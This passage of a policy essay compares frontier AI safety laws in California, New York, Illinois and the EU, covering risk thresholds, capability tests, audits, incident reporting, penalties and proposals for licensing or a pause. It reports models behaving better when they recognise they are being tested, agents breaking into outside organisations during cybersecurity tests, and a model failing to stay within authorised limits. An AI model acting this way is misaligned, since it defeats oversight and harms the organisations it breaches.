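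- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. It covers deliberate misuse and models that escape control, but leaves out many failures that regulators worry about in other learned systems. Suppose a model managing a power company's grid misreads a sensor and causes a blackout that kills 200 people. The law probably wouldn't treat this as a catastrophic risk, because nobody built a weapon, the model did nothing resembling a crime, and it never evaded control. The law also wouldn't cover a model whose bad medical advice killed 1,000 people one at a time, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident.

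The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. According to CSIS, it covers death or serious harm to one person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A narrow definition keeps the developer's attention on the worst outcomes, and other laws cover some of the rest. But it is odd for a law about catastrophe to leave out a deadly blackout because the model caused it by mistake.

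The word "foreseeable" leaves out even more. Kolt's argument for preparing for extreme events is largely about events nobody predicts. A developer can't plan for each of them, but it could still keep general safeguards, such as a tested way to shut a model down.

### Thresholds that developers choose

A large developer covered by SB 53 must publish a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The developer must follow its own framework and review it at least once a year. The law doesn't set the capability thresholds or a tolerable level of risk.

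This gives the developer a reason to write a vague framework. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that completes at least 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if a model shows advanced skill. If both release a model that completes 30%, the attorney general can easily show that the first company broke its promise, while the second has probably complied.

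A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be reasonable if one company's caution would no longer reduce the total risk. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

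An earlier, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead requires them to describe in detail how they handle catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's SB 53 also became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

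There are reasons for a lighter law besides lobbying. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design safeguards but gives public bodies some power to check. A badly chosen test written into law could direct effort to the wrong danger. A legislature could avoid this by setting an overall duty, such as the one New York dropped, and letting a specialist agency update the tests.

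Large developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, leave a margin for error, and proceed only if the model stays within that level. The developer chooses the level but must justify the choice to the European Commission. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

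### What capability tests can show

Testers usually check whether a model crosses a threshold by giving it simulated versions of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), which tests whether models can reproduce published AI research, shows how much a model's score can depend on the test set-up. OpenAI's o1 model scored 13% in the original set-up. When testers changed the instructions and stopped it from ending its work early, it scored 24%. The same change lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21% to 16%, so neither set-up produced the best score for both models. A criminal who spends months on a model may get it to perform better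 than a tester who has two weeks.

A developer that can't rule out a danger can add safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. The American state laws don't require developers to add safeguards in such cases.

Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from both tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

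Models' ability to recognise tests can distort results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The training cut this behaviour in o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that models misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Suppose a model hides information in 5% of real cases but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1% instead of 5%.

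Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by copying real tasks closely. They can also examine the model's internal workings. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders can run such checks only if the developer grants them deep access to the model or the law requires it.

### Safeguards after the tests

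When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually adds filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who is using the model, and better protection against theft. These measures can make misuse considerably harder. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the time experts needed to get past one developer's safeguards against biological misuse rose in six months from ten minutes to more than seven hours. But the institute got past the safeguards of every model it tested.

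Seven hours of expert work would stop most casual users but not a determined group. A developer can improve its chances of stopping such a group by watching for repeated attempts, unless it has published the model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model on private computers and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Reports, audits and penalties

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
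|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Outside checks | External evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Developer says whether it used any | Developer says whether it used any | Annual audit of compliance |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
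| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules.

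Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit. According to the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but California dropped the requirement. In Illinois, an auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors with a financial stake in the developer and gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying.

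This audit checks compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible. A developer with a weak framework can pass by following it. The audit could still catch a company that skips promised tests, and it would give an outsider regular access to the company's records. The EU's Code does call for outside evaluation of the model itself, but CSIS notes that a developer can avoid this if it can't find suitable experts or if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough.

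The American penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. An American developer might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its safety promises, but a developer that expects to gain billions by releasing a model first has little reason to fear the fine itself.

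Employees may reveal what reports and audits miss. SB 53 protects staff who tell the authorities about a serious danger, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. CSIS criticises New York for removing whistleblower protections from RAISE.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed

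OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April.

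Probably neither company had to report these events under SB 53. The law's "critical safety incidents" are thefts of model weights or losses of control that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Nobody was hurt in the break-ins, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. Like the federal order on self-driving cars, SB 53 leaves out many dangerous failures that do little harm. The EU's Code covers more of these failures, because it counts a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured.

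A shorter deadline would have helped little, because the period starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Better monitoring and a duty to tell the victim would matter more. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the Hugging Face break-in and published reports in August. No state law gave them a right to the records they needed. Ziosi expects serious incidents to become more frequent and argues that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about them.

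In September OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they will when a rival is about to overtake the company or the warning is less clear. If OpenAI had gone ahead, California could not have blocked the release under SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force. The state's attorney general could only have sought a penalty, and only if the company had broken the law, for example by ignoring its own framework.

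CSIS reports that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the state laws passed since includes that duty. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model offered in Europe, but a recall cannot undo a disaster that the model has already caused.

### Washington and the states

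The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies give officials access to models before release. The government acted more forcefully that same month, when it used export controls to stop people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model. Those controls restrict who can use a model but don't require the model to be safe.

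On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary. Tam's summary of the emerging rules, *United States*, describes bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports and pre-release testing.

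Congress might also override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That could eliminate the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one.

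A single national rule would save companies from preparing similar documents for several states, and a disaster in one state could harm people in others. But if the federal rule is weaker, the country will lose the chance to learn whether audits work in Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a similar bill in Utah had already failed after the White House opposed it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what they will do about AI as unclear.

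### Resilience, licences or a pause

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should mainly make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because such restrictions are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and leave everyone dependent on those companies, whose safeguards may all fail. They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud across thousands of messages.

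Kolt agrees that society needs several unrelated safeguards, but he would also regulate developers before harm occurs. The two positions differ most on harm that happens too fast for anyone to adapt. Resilience works well against fraud, because banks learn from each attack and the early losses are limited, but it is a poor substitute for prevention if the first successful attack kills a million people. Better disease surveillance and faster software repairs are worth paying for under either view, and they would still help if a restricted model leaked.

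Licensing would prevent a company from training or releasing a frontier model until a regulator approved. OpenAI supported the idea in 2023, according to CSIS. The amended RAISE Act requires only registration, in which a large developer files a statement naming its owners and a contact, and pays its share of the costs. A licence would put the burden of proof on the developer and give the regulator a clear power to refuse. But licensing could protect established companies from new competitors, and a regulator with no reliable test for safety would have to refuse almost everyone or approve models on weak evidence. Licensing the company might be more practical than licensing each model, because a regulator can check whether a developer protects its models from theft and monitors its agents even if it can't tell how dangerous the next model will be.

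Evaluators who work inside the company could supply some of the missing evidence. Amodei's November proposal for evaluators with "employee-like access" resembles the American nuclear regulator's practice of stationing inspectors at reactors. The evaluators could see failed tests, earlier versions of a model and arguments among staff, all of which a published report may leave out. They might also come to share the company's outlook, a risk the nuclear regulator limits by normally moving its inspectors after seven years. If the company grants access voluntarily, it can withdraw that access when the evaluators find something serious.

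Some people would stop the most ambitious development. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and place large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. If nobody can show that more capable models are safe, a strict acceptance standard implies a ban. The main objections are that some countries might cheat or refuse to sign, that people would lose the benefits of better models, and that companies might make a sudden leap when the ban ended.

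The value of a pause depends on numbers that nobody can verify. Suppose a one-year pause leads to 100,000 deaths because better medicines arrive later. If it also cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by half a percentage point, it saves five million lives on average. If it cuts the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it saves 10,000, and the pause does more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a fair objection to an expensive global ban, but the risk could still be large even if nobody estimates it.

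A narrower power would depend less on those numbers. After a serious incident, a regulator could stop one developer from training or releasing a particular model until it had corrected the fault, much as California's DMV kept Waymo off freeways. This wouldn't prevent a disaster that came without warning, but it would let the regulator respond to events like the 2026 break-ins before a worse one followed. On 18 November, California published recommendations that include ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Tam reports that some of the bills in Congress would also create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.
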